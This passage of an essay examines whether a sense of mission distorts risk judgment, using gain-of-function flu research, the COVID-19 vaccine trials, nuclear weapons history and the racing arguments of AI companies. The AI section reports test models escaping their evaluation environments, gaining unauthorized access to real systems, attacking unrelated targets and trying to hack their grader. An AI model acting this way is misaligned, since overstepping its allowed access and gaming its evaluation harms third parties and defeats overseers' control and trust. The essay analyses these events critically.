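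Both men said the work could save lives, because health officials who knew which mutations let the virus spread could watch for them in birds and prepare vaccines sooner. The experiments also provided evidence against the view of some scientists that H5N1 could not cause a human pandemic. Critics replied that surveillance of birds was too patchy to give a useful warning, and that the virus might start to spread through mutations the laboratories hadn't found. Neither side could measure how many lives the knowledge would save.

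Fouchier's description of the danger changed during the dispute. In November 2011 he told *Science* that his virus was probably one of the most dangerous anyone could make. In December, a US advisory board recommended that journals leave out the details of both experiments. In February 2012 he stressed that the virus spread less easily than pandemic flu and that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died. Both descriptions could be true, since a virus may be extremely dangerous in principle and still spread poorly in a cage. But each suited his position at the time, first as a scientist announcing an important discovery and then as one who wanted permission to publish it. The board reversed its recommendation in March, and both papers appeared that year.

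The argument over laboratory escape produced something rare, two numerical estimates of the same danger. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby started from accident records. These suggested about a 0.2% chance that someone would catch a dangerous microbe in a high-security laboratory in a given year. They combined this with a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a highly transmissible flu would spread widely, which gives

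0.2% × 5% = 0.01%, and 0.2% × 60% ≈ 0.1%

as the chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory did such work. They thought a pandemic of this kind could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, that means 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory per year.

Fouchier replied in 2015 that general accident records were a poor guide to the risk at his laboratory, which had extra containment, vaccinated staff and a plan to isolate anyone exposed. He calculated that an escape from it would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years, a probability at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

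Fouchier had a fair point about using records from other laboratories, but his figure can't be right as an overall risk because, as Ord and colleagues argued about safety arguments, the calculation itself may be flawed. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contained a serious flaw, and that in this case Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure was correct. The yearly risk would then be about 1 in 10 million, or 3,300 times what he claimed. Protective measures may also fail together for the same reason. For example, a worker who doesn't notice an exposure won't go into isolation.

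The SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. The flu virus that spread around the world in 1977, just after the swine flu program ended, was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, which is why many scientists think it came from a freezer. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was a more likely source than a laboratory accident. If so, a project meant to protect people caused an epidemic, but the episode is weak evidence of how often viruses escape from modern laboratories.

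The belief that one is saving lives can't explain this disagreement by itself, because both sides thought they were preventing a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate fits the idea that people underrate the danger of work they want to do. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the work to stop, so they could have overrated its danger. Fouchier also had a career and a laboratory at stake, which would have given him a motive to see his work as safe even if he had no wish to save anyone.

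Flu researchers voluntarily paused the experiments in January 2012, planning to stop for 60 days, but resumed only after a year. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS more dangerous. This followed a series of accidents in government laboratories, including one in which CDC staff contaminated a milder flu sample with H5N1 and shipped it out. The government allowed funding again in December 2017, subject to a special review.

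The rules are now much stricter. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. Two of these are helping it spread more easily and changing which species it infects, so new versions of the ferret experiments could well fall under the ban. Research that only might produce such a result can go ahead after a single national review body has examined it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the ban the first explicit prohibition.

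The policy sets no numerical limit, so scientists still have to judge the danger. The lead researcher first decides whether a project falls under the policy and must certify the answer in writing. To guard against bias, an institutional committee without conflicts of interest helps assess risky proposals, and the national body can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared no problem.

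Caution may also lead to deaths. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology warns that the ban will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Lipsitch had long wanted tighter rules, but he thinks the wording is so unclear that it could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. The report adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspensions last until the funding agencies issue guidance and set up the new review system.

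### The COVID-19 vaccine trials

By the summer of 2020, COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, and the makers of the first vaccines had more reason than almost anyone to think that millions of lives depended on them. They still gave half of their trial volunteers a placebo. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people, and Moderna enrolled about 30,000. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, 8 people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. In Moderna's trial, 11 vaccinated people and 185 in the placebo group fell ill, a reduction of about 94%.

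The US government's Operation Warp Speed separated making a vaccine from using it, as Alexander had asked in 1976. It paid several companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have thrown the doses away and lost the money. Because doses were ready soon after the trials ended, waiting for the results delayed vaccination much less.

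The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also said in advance what would count as success. In June it announced that a vaccine should prevent at least half of cases. In October it asked companies to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. This rule made authorization before the November election practically impossible, and the FDA published it despite White House resistance. Data monitoring committees watched the results, and two companies each paused their trials worldwide to investigate one volunteer's illness.

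These people weren't necessarily wiser than their predecessors. COVID-19 was so widespread that a trial could get an answer within months, whereas nobody was catching swine flu in 1976, so no trial could have shown whether the vaccine prevented it. Volunteers also couldn't get a COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial, so joining one raised their chance of getting it from zero to about half. Breast cancer patients, by contrast, were more likely to get the treatment being tested if they stayed out of the trials. This difference narrowed once the COVID-19 vaccines proved effective. Volunteers in the placebo groups wanted the vaccine, the companies offered it to them, and the comparison with placebo largely ended within months.

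Self-interest also helped keep vaccine makers careful, because a company whose vaccine frightened the public would have sold little of it. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that they would get a COVID-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September. That month, nine chief executives publicly promised not to seek approval without proper trial results.

More than 140,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between the start of the two big vaccine trials in late July and the first authorization in December. Earlier approval would have saved some of them, but only some, because there were few doses at first. That is clear only because these vaccines worked. CureVac, a German company using the same basic technology, found in 2021 that its vaccine prevented only about 48% of cases. An official who had trusted the technology without a trial could have given millions of people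 the weaker product.

The Covid-19 vaccine trials would not have caught Guillain-Barré syndrome, the side effect that ended the 1976 swine flu program. About 22,000 people received the vaccine in Pfizer's trial. At a rate of ten extra cases per million, one would expect 0.2 extra cases among them. Only monitoring after approval can find a risk that small, and the 1976 program did this monitoring well.

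Russia, by contrast, approved its Sputnik V Covid-19 vaccine on August 11, 2020, after testing it on 76 people. The vaccine's reported efficacy in a later, large trial was about 92%. The officials who approved it could not have known that in August, and they would have had the same evidence then if the vaccine had worked as poorly as CureVac's.

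## Case histories from weapons programs

The officials who approved Sputnik V without a large trial could find out later whether they had guessed right. In 1942 a few American physicists faced a question that nobody could safely settle by experiment, because the feared result was a fire that would burn up the atmosphere. Many people in the American nuclear weapons programs believed they were saving the world, first from Hitler and later from Soviet conquest or nuclear war. The government has since released many of their records, so researchers can compare their claims with what they knew at the time.

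### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In July 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered theorists at Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb would work. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski were among them, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of uranium. Teller was already more interested in fusion, in which light nuclei join together, and he hoped to use a fission bomb to set off a much larger fusion bomb. That led him to ask whether a fission bomb might also start a fusion reaction in the nitrogen in the air.

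Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, prints a 1991 interview in which Bethe described how he and Oppenheimer responded to Teller's suggestion that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Oppenheimer thought it a terrible possibility and went to tell Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago branch of the bomb project. Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely" and thought that Teller was soon convinced. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

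For a fire like this to spread, each newly heated region of air has to produce more energy than it loses. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which requires an enormous temperature. But very hot air is also full of loose electrons, which give off radiation as they pass the nuclei. Cold air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The outcome depends on the ratio

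energy lost by radiation / energy produced by fusion

If the ratio is below 1, the fire can grow. If it is above 1, the fire goes out.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin worked through this in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report. Where they lacked measurements, they assumed the worst, for instance that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched. Even then, the ratio of energy lost to energy produced by fusion never fell below about 1.6, as the historian Alex Wellerstein explains in a comment that Horgan reprints. That is a thin margin for a calculation about the end of the world, since fusion would only have to produce 60% more energy than they assumed to eliminate that margin.

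However, the ratio got that low only at about 100 billion degrees, thousands of times hotter than the center of the Sun. The hot region would also have needed a radius of about 57 meters. Heating that much air to that temperature would take the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of uranium, but the first atomic bomb fissioned little more than one kilogram of fuel. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still recommended more research, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

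LA-602 dates from August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, so we can't tell from it exactly what the physicists had worked out before the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943. Bethe's statements grew firmer over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time magazine, he told a Senate committee that igniting the atmosphere seemed "extremely unlikely," and Bethe (1946) called public concern about it "very well taken." By 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense." Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by then and played down how much doubt there had been in 1945.

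The most famous number in the story is the least reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of disaster was below three in a million. Horgan gives Buck's figure as slightly less than one in three million, about nine times smaller. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton, and Nautilus doubts how much of her interview took place, because many quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. LA-602 gives a ratio of losses to gains but no probability, so it is unclear where such a figure could have come from.

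If Compton did set that limit, it was strict in terms of expected deaths. A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then alive amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, fewer than the war caused on an average day. But that figure leaves out future generations and assumes the calculation behind the probability was sound.

### Who checked, and who never heard

Belief in the mission doesn't seem to have weakened the checking. Teller, who raised the alarm, was also the group's strongest advocate of a fusion bomb. Oppenheimer took the question to a superior at once. Compton later said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, so he at least put avoiding that risk above the mission. In 1951, before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked a group under the physicist Gregory Breit to redo the calculation from first principles, and the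 group reached essentially the same answer.

It is harder to say that the mission prompted the checking. The physicists and their families would have died along with everyone else, which is reason enough to check. The work also took only a few theorists and didn't delay the bomb. Their judgment would have faced a real test if the ratio had been 0.9 under pessimistic assumptions while they believed Germany might be ahead.

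Almost nobody outside the project had a say. In *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg found no evidence that the scientists told American political leaders about the question. Hitler did hear about it. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue without limit, and getting no clear answer. Hitler was displeased, but Nautilus attributes the German project's slow progress to doubts that a bomb would be ready in time to matter.

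Secrecy also kept the answer from people who needed it. Bethe said Compton never saw the calculations that settled the matter, and that the fear was still "spooking" him in 1959. The public could not read LA-602 until 1973. In 1946 Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who worked on high pressures, worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but thought an outsider would find the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe very weak.

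The same project took the more ordinary danger of fallout less seriously. The army did not warn people living near the Trinity site about the test, and radioactive dust fell on some of their land. A warning would have given away the secret, but the nitrogen calculation could be checked in secret. That difference explains the contrast better than any belief about saving the world, which was the same in both cases.

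### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He hated the idea of an atomic bomb, but he worked on one because he feared that Hitler would get his own and thought that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using it. Late that year, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he left in December.

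Many of Rotblat's colleagues had joined for the same reason he did, but hardly anyone else left when that reason disappeared. In a 1985 essay, he wrote that the most common motive for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some scientists hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. Moving from one justification to the next looks like escalation of commitment, but a quick end to the Pacific war was a real benefit and could have been a reasonable motive for staying.

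Rotblat also wanted to return to Europe because his wife was trapped in Poland. Security officers, who suspected him of spying, had him agree to give his colleagues only that reason, so the others at Los Alamos couldn't treat his departure as evidence that the project was a mistake. He left after reconsidering whether the bomb was needed, not because of the ignition question, and there is no sign that he judged the bomb's physical dangers differently from those who stayed.

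### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

After the war, the bomb's creators disagreed about whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use fusion. In 1949 Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi advised the government that it was "an evil thing considered in any light." Teller thought the United States had to have one, and President Truman ordered work to continue. By early 1954 the Soviet Union had tested a bomb that used fusion, and the Americans were preparing Bravo, the first test in the Castle series, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Kunkle and Ristvet write in *Castle Bravo* (2013) that some scientists, senators and generals believed the future of the "Free World" might depend on the result.

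On March 1, 1954, the device exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, while the designers' best estimate had been about 6 million. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* traces the error to the lithium in the fuel. About 40% of it was lithium-6, which the designers knew would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But the explosion's fastest neutrons split lithium-7 as well, which made much more tritium.

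This looks like plain ignorance. A team that wanted a powerful weapon had little motive to underestimate its power, and the designers allowed for being wrong. In February they had sent the task force an upper limit of 15 megatons, which they didn't expect but wanted safety planners to take into account. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, privately thought the yield could be even higher and kept the aircraft farther away. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives.

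They also argue that the high yield wasn't the main cause of the disaster on the inhabited islands. Later in the series, a 7-megaton test produced a cloud almost as tall as Bravo's, which spread to 45 miles across within ten minutes. A 6-megaton Bravo would still have contaminated Rongelap, an atoll about 100 miles to the east. Both authors work for institutions that build or study nuclear weapons, but arguing that the accident would have happened even at the planned yield doesn't make those institutions look better.

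The more serious error was about where the radioactive debris would go. In 1952 the Americans had tested a 10.4-megaton device called Mike and could account for only about 5% of its debris. Planners thought most of the rest was trapped in the stratosphere, where it would lose much of its radioactivity before coming down. They therefore expected Bravo's dangerous fallout to come from a column about 15 miles wide. But much of it came from the top of the cloud, which spread to nearly 100 miles across and dropped coarse particles of coral within hours.

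The planners added some safety margins. They counted 12 hours of fallout instead of 6 and included finer particles than before, which doubled the area they treated as dangerous. When a staff weather officer suggested paying less attention to the wind because so much debris would stay in the stratosphere, the task force refused. But it gave too little thought to the risk that debris high in the cloud would fall, although one scientist had already reported possible fallout from the top of the Mike cloud.

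### Firing despite the wind

At a briefing around midnight before the test, forecasters said that the winds at about 10,000 feet were light and variable. As a worst case, they assumed a 10-knot wind from the west, which they calculated would carry debris to Rongelap in 12 to 15 hours. *The Bravo Accident*, a history of the test, explains that the task force expected the debris to have decayed to safe levels by then. Two hours before the explosion, the forecast hadn't changed, and the commander, Percy Clarkson, confirmed his order to fire.

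Potentially lethal fallout reached the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll within five hours. Children on Rongelap played in the powdery fallout, according to the National Security Archive, and the evacuation came two days later. Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that about 665 islanders were overexposed. Fallout also hit a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died that September.

Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the public that the wind had shifted. The task force's weather officers objected, because the important high-altitude winds had differed from the forecast by only about 10 degrees, well within the normal error. Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the more damaging story that Clarkson knowingly sent fallout toward the islanders. The low winds that worried people at midnight carried little debris to Rongelap. The fallout there came from the high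 cloud, which the planners had misunderstood.

The order to fire was reasonable if the fallout model was right. The decision that looks most like motivated judgment came months earlier. Before Mike, when nobody knew what a huge explosion would do, the task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. For Castle, budgets were tighter, and planners wanted to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. The missing Mike debris could have fallen unseen into the ocean, but planners took its absence as evidence of safety, which made the cheaper plan look responsible.

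This doesn't prove bad faith. The military had 28 of its own people on Rongerik, even farther east than Rongelap, and had to evacuate them too. A shortage of money is also enough to explain why a planner would prefer the convenient reading, without any belief in saving the free world. The mission probably mattered more indirectly, by making a long postponement very unattractive. But Mike's planners also thought their test was vital to national security, and they still moved people out of the way.

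### The X-ray laser

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete." One proposed part of this missile defense was an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. The bomb's radiation would energize thin rods, and in the instant before the explosion destroyed them, the rods would fire beams at enemy missiles. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory were already working on the laser. Teller, its best-known champion, was promising something very close to rescue from nuclear war.

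Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons work, thought that Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood were misleading officials about the laser. He complained, resigned his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined the dispute in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), which presents Teller and Wood's claims alongside Woodruff's objections.

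| Who received the claim | What Teller or Wood told them | Woodruff's view |
|---|---|---|
| George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, December 1983 | Test results were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and the laser was ready for engineering | The agreement was only "qualitative," and basic physics questions remained |
| Paul Nitze, chief arms negotiator, December 1984 | One device the size of a desk could potentially shoot down all Soviet land-based missiles | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" |
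| William Casey, director of the CIA, April 1985 | Tests had reached particular levels of laser energy and efficiency | They hadn't reached either level |

Teller's letter to Keyworth followed a test in which the laser seemed to have worked, but a working laser was still far from a weapon. The desk-sized device was a newer design, Super-Excalibur, with a far more intense planned beam. When Teller described it to Nitze, nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion. In 1986 the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, told Congress that no data supported the claim about the Soviet missiles, although he told the auditors that no data refuted it.

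The evidence for the simpler design was weakening too. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) describes press reports that flawed instruments had given inaccurate readings, and confirms that the Department of Energy had rearranged its equipment. According to GAO (1986), the department had no doubt that the laser had worked, but didn't yet know how intense its beam could become. Wood based his CIA briefing on results that Livermore corrected a few months later. Between late 1983 and mid-1985, Teller's claims grew from a successful experiment to a possible defense against an entire missile force, while the measurements behind the program became less certain.

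Overstating the benefits of a missile shield can also lead people to underestimate the danger of an attack. Soviet land-based missiles carried roughly 6,000 warheads. If a president believed a shield would stop 99% of them when it would stop only 90%, he would expect 60 explosions and get 600. He might also take more risks in a crisis.

Woodruff drafted written corrections to Keyworth and Nitze, but Batzel preferred that he not send them. Batzel said Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller to be a "technical optimist." He objected to the Nitze letter because it discussed budgets, and told Woodruff to make his case in person. Woodruff spoke to both men, spending about two hours with Nitze, but left Nitze no written record. He never managed to see Casey or to correct Teller's similar letter to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser.

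The GAO audit only partly vindicates Woodruff, because it found that Livermore's official statements, including his own, resembled most of the claims he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's letter to Keyworth, Woodruff wrote that two of the three measurements were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, though he added that nobody could yet tell whether a weapon was feasible. Laboratory scientists disagreed about which statements were accurate. Teller had also included qualifications such as "in principle" and "considerable luck."

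But the auditors judged Teller against the official statements without checking whether those statements were true. If the whole laboratory was too optimistic, he would still pass. Congressman Pete Stark demanded that the auditors retract the report as "inaccurate, misleading, and biased," but they refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

The similarity between the two sides suggests that funding is part of the explanation. Livermore needed money for tests, and Woodruff's unsent letter to Nitze estimated that the less ambitious laser would need about $150 million a year in extra funding for several years. Secrecy helped the optimists, because outside physicists couldn't examine the results. Career ambition is a weaker explanation for Teller, who was in his seventies and already famous, though he may have wanted one more triumph. Woodruff also believed in Super-Excalibur,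 which he called "a very good idea" and wanted to develop as fast as possible, but he thought it was much too early to sell it as more than a concept.

The X-ray laser never became a weapon. In the late 1980s Teller and Wood switched to promoting small interceptors that needed no nuclear explosion, and in 1992 the United States stopped the underground tests that the laser depended on.

A habit of technical optimism fits Teller's errors in the first and last of these episodes better than a wish to save humanity does. In 1942 he overestimated how easily a bomb could ignite the air, and in 1984 he overestimated what a bomb could do to Soviet missiles. Both times he expected too much from a nuclear explosion, although the first error made a project look more dangerous and the second made one look more valuable. In 1942 Bethe checked Teller's figures and told him they were wrong. In the 1980s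 Livermore's director held back Woodruff's written corrections, and some officials who had read Teller's letters or heard Wood's briefing never heard Woodruff's side.

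## What AI builders say and do about risk

Teller promised protection from a danger that already existed, whereas the companies building the most advanced AI promise cures and abundance while warning that their own products could kill everyone. Any theory that people who see themselves as rescuers stop seeing danger has to explain why these builders describe the danger publicly and keep building.

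### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their work is for

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published a charter in 2018 that states its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This is at most a mild salvation framing, because the stated aim is to benefit everyone rather than save them. OpenAI also promises in the charter that if another careful project comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. People convinced that only they could be trusted probably wouldn't have made that promise.

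OpenAI's current aims sound more like engineering. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, lists three in *An Alien Mind* (2026). The most urgent is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, which means getting AI to do the right thing by human standards. The others are to deliver scientific progress and economic growth, and to give everyone a personal AGI.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude, came closer to describing AI as salvation in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 and defeat most diseases. But he began by explaining that he seldom wrote about such things because he disliked hearing AI leaders talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He also thought it dangerous to see companies as shaping the world on their own, or to describe practical goals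 in religious terms. The essay ends in fairly religious language, calling the future it describes "a thing of transcendent beauty," though it says people today may play "some small role" in it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turns to the dangers of AI, which include AI systems seizing control, terrorists using it to make biological weapons, and dictators using it to gain power. He warns against "doomerism," by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He also rejects the slogan that no action is too extreme when humanity's fate is at stake, because he thinks it leads to backlash. He writes that the odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

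Amodei's sense of urgency is partly personal. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. Anyone with that history would feel the harm of delay. But neither the history nor his warning against grandiosity shows how well he judges danger, since nobody can diagnose or rule out communal narcissism from an essay.

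### "If we don't, somebody else will"

Builders who think AI might kill everyone usually justify building it by saying that others will build it anyway. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI that December. Several years later, a group left OpenAI and founded Anthropic.

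In his January essay Amodei argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, added that Anthropic could make AI less dangerous overall than it would be if the company didn't exist. The full argument needs five premises:

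1. Powerful AI will arrive at about the same time whether or not this company builds it.
2. How dangerous it is depends on who builds it and how.
3. This company is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. By competing, it can make its rivals more careful too.
5. If the danger became too great, it would notice and stop.

In the earlier race example, the first premise removes the six points for speeding up the race. The third and fourth premises lower the risk from 20% to 15%.

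Amodei calls the fourth premise a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

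The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mainly attacks that concession, though he had written in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the January essay slightly improved his view of Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's example draws rivals into two races, one toward better safety practices and one toward superintelligence. If even the best practices are far from good enough, the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the faster race to superintelligence. Amodei writes that the method works to some extent for companies that aren't leading, so a company could give up some influence to avoid some of the acceleration.

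A company that accepts the argument must also believe that it is easy to replace as a builder but hard to replace as a good influence. Both may be true, since many teams can train a large model and fewer may be willing to publish its faults. But the second belief flatters the company, and most of the evidence for it comes from the company itself.

OpenAI makes a similar argument. Pachocki writes that the company sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He gives the same reason for OpenAI's work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly design their successors. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful AI to protect them from other powerful AI.

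OpenAI entered the AI race because of Google, and Anthropic now stays in it because of its rivals. Each decision may have been sound at the time, but together they have produced more competitors, all of whom can cite the others as a reason to keep racing.

### The record of 2026

The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it failed to control their risks. The company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned the same month. In his letter, quoted in The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises*, he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most" and said he had seen the problem in himself and in the organization.

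During the summer, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke out of their test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. The companies announced the incidents about a week apart. The more serious case involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and also tried to hack the system that was grading them. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, and in August OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks.

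OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3. Three days later its chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company published a second post the same day, in which it said its researchers now got 3.1 days of machine work for each day of their own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also stressed in that post that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

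Pachocki openly says that greatly accelerating AI research isn't the right collective choice, but that OpenAI must work on self-improvement to stay at the frontier. Despite the tension, a person can hold both views consistently, just as someone can favor higher taxes without sending the government extra money.

On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and left the industry. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, from 2026, at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." He complained that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly, so "they must do it themselves, despite the risk." Coxon thought Anthropic's efforts were genuine, but he believed no company could responsibly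 build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

Coxon reached more than 100 million people overnight, whereas Rotblat had agreed to hide his reasons when he left Los Alamos. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't "clearly on track" to have one. He considered the risk from current models low.

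Amodei published his call for slower progress on September 12. The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that compares their texts. Coxon had said that a solution might need a temporary ban on improving what models can do. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." The blog post concludes that they agree about the danger but disagree about who should control the response.

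In his essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. They are supposed to check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. Pachocki suggests that independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety standards for the whole industry.

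Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can supervise an AI company that has invited them in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government requires it. An evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's employees earn may also end up applying for a job there. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the testing group Amodei gives as an example, has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Still, METR published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August, and Amodei cites it in his essay.

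### Which judgment might be wrong

Hubinger's estimate is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people who need a project to go ahead come to think it safe. He puts the risk at over 10% for one decade, while the median specialist in the 2022 extinction tournament gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100. He may be overrating the danger, but nobody can check an extinction estimate in time to use the result. One of Amodei's warnings will be easier to check. In September he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. But a year without such a takeover wouldn't refute him if companies had acted on the warning.

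A high estimate of the total danger also doesn't show whether a company is increasing or reducing that danger. If the true chance of extinction is 10%, Hubinger's estimate could be exactly right whether the chance would have been 11% or 9% without Anthropic. As in the race example, the decision to build depends on that difference, but the builders don't estimate it in their public essays.

People who are pessimistic about the distant future can also be careless about next week's test. Presumably neither company expected its models to break out when it ran those evaluations. But a single escape is weak evidence that they misjudged the risk. A company that correctly estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of escape per test still has a 63% chance of at least one escape in 1,000 tests. To judge calibration, outsiders would need to know how many tests the companies ran and what they expected beforehand.

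There is more reason to suspect that builders overrate their own reliability. In January Amodei called it feasible, though difficult, to train Claude during 2026 to almost never violate the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic trains it to follow. Within months the company was investigating its models' unauthorized access to real systems. The goal may still prove reasonable, since "almost never" allows a few failures. In November he wrote that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy," but he did not say what record would have counted against it.

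Amodei's view of his rivals matters as much as his view of Anthropic. In January he wrote that some AI companies had shown "disturbing negligence" about models that sexualize children, and that this made him doubt they would deal with the risk of AI escaping control. Carelessness about one harm is some evidence of carelessness about another. But disapproval alone can also raise risk estimates, as it did in the experiments on parents who left children alone. An outsider can't tell how much of Amodei's doubt comes from the evidence and how much from disapproval.

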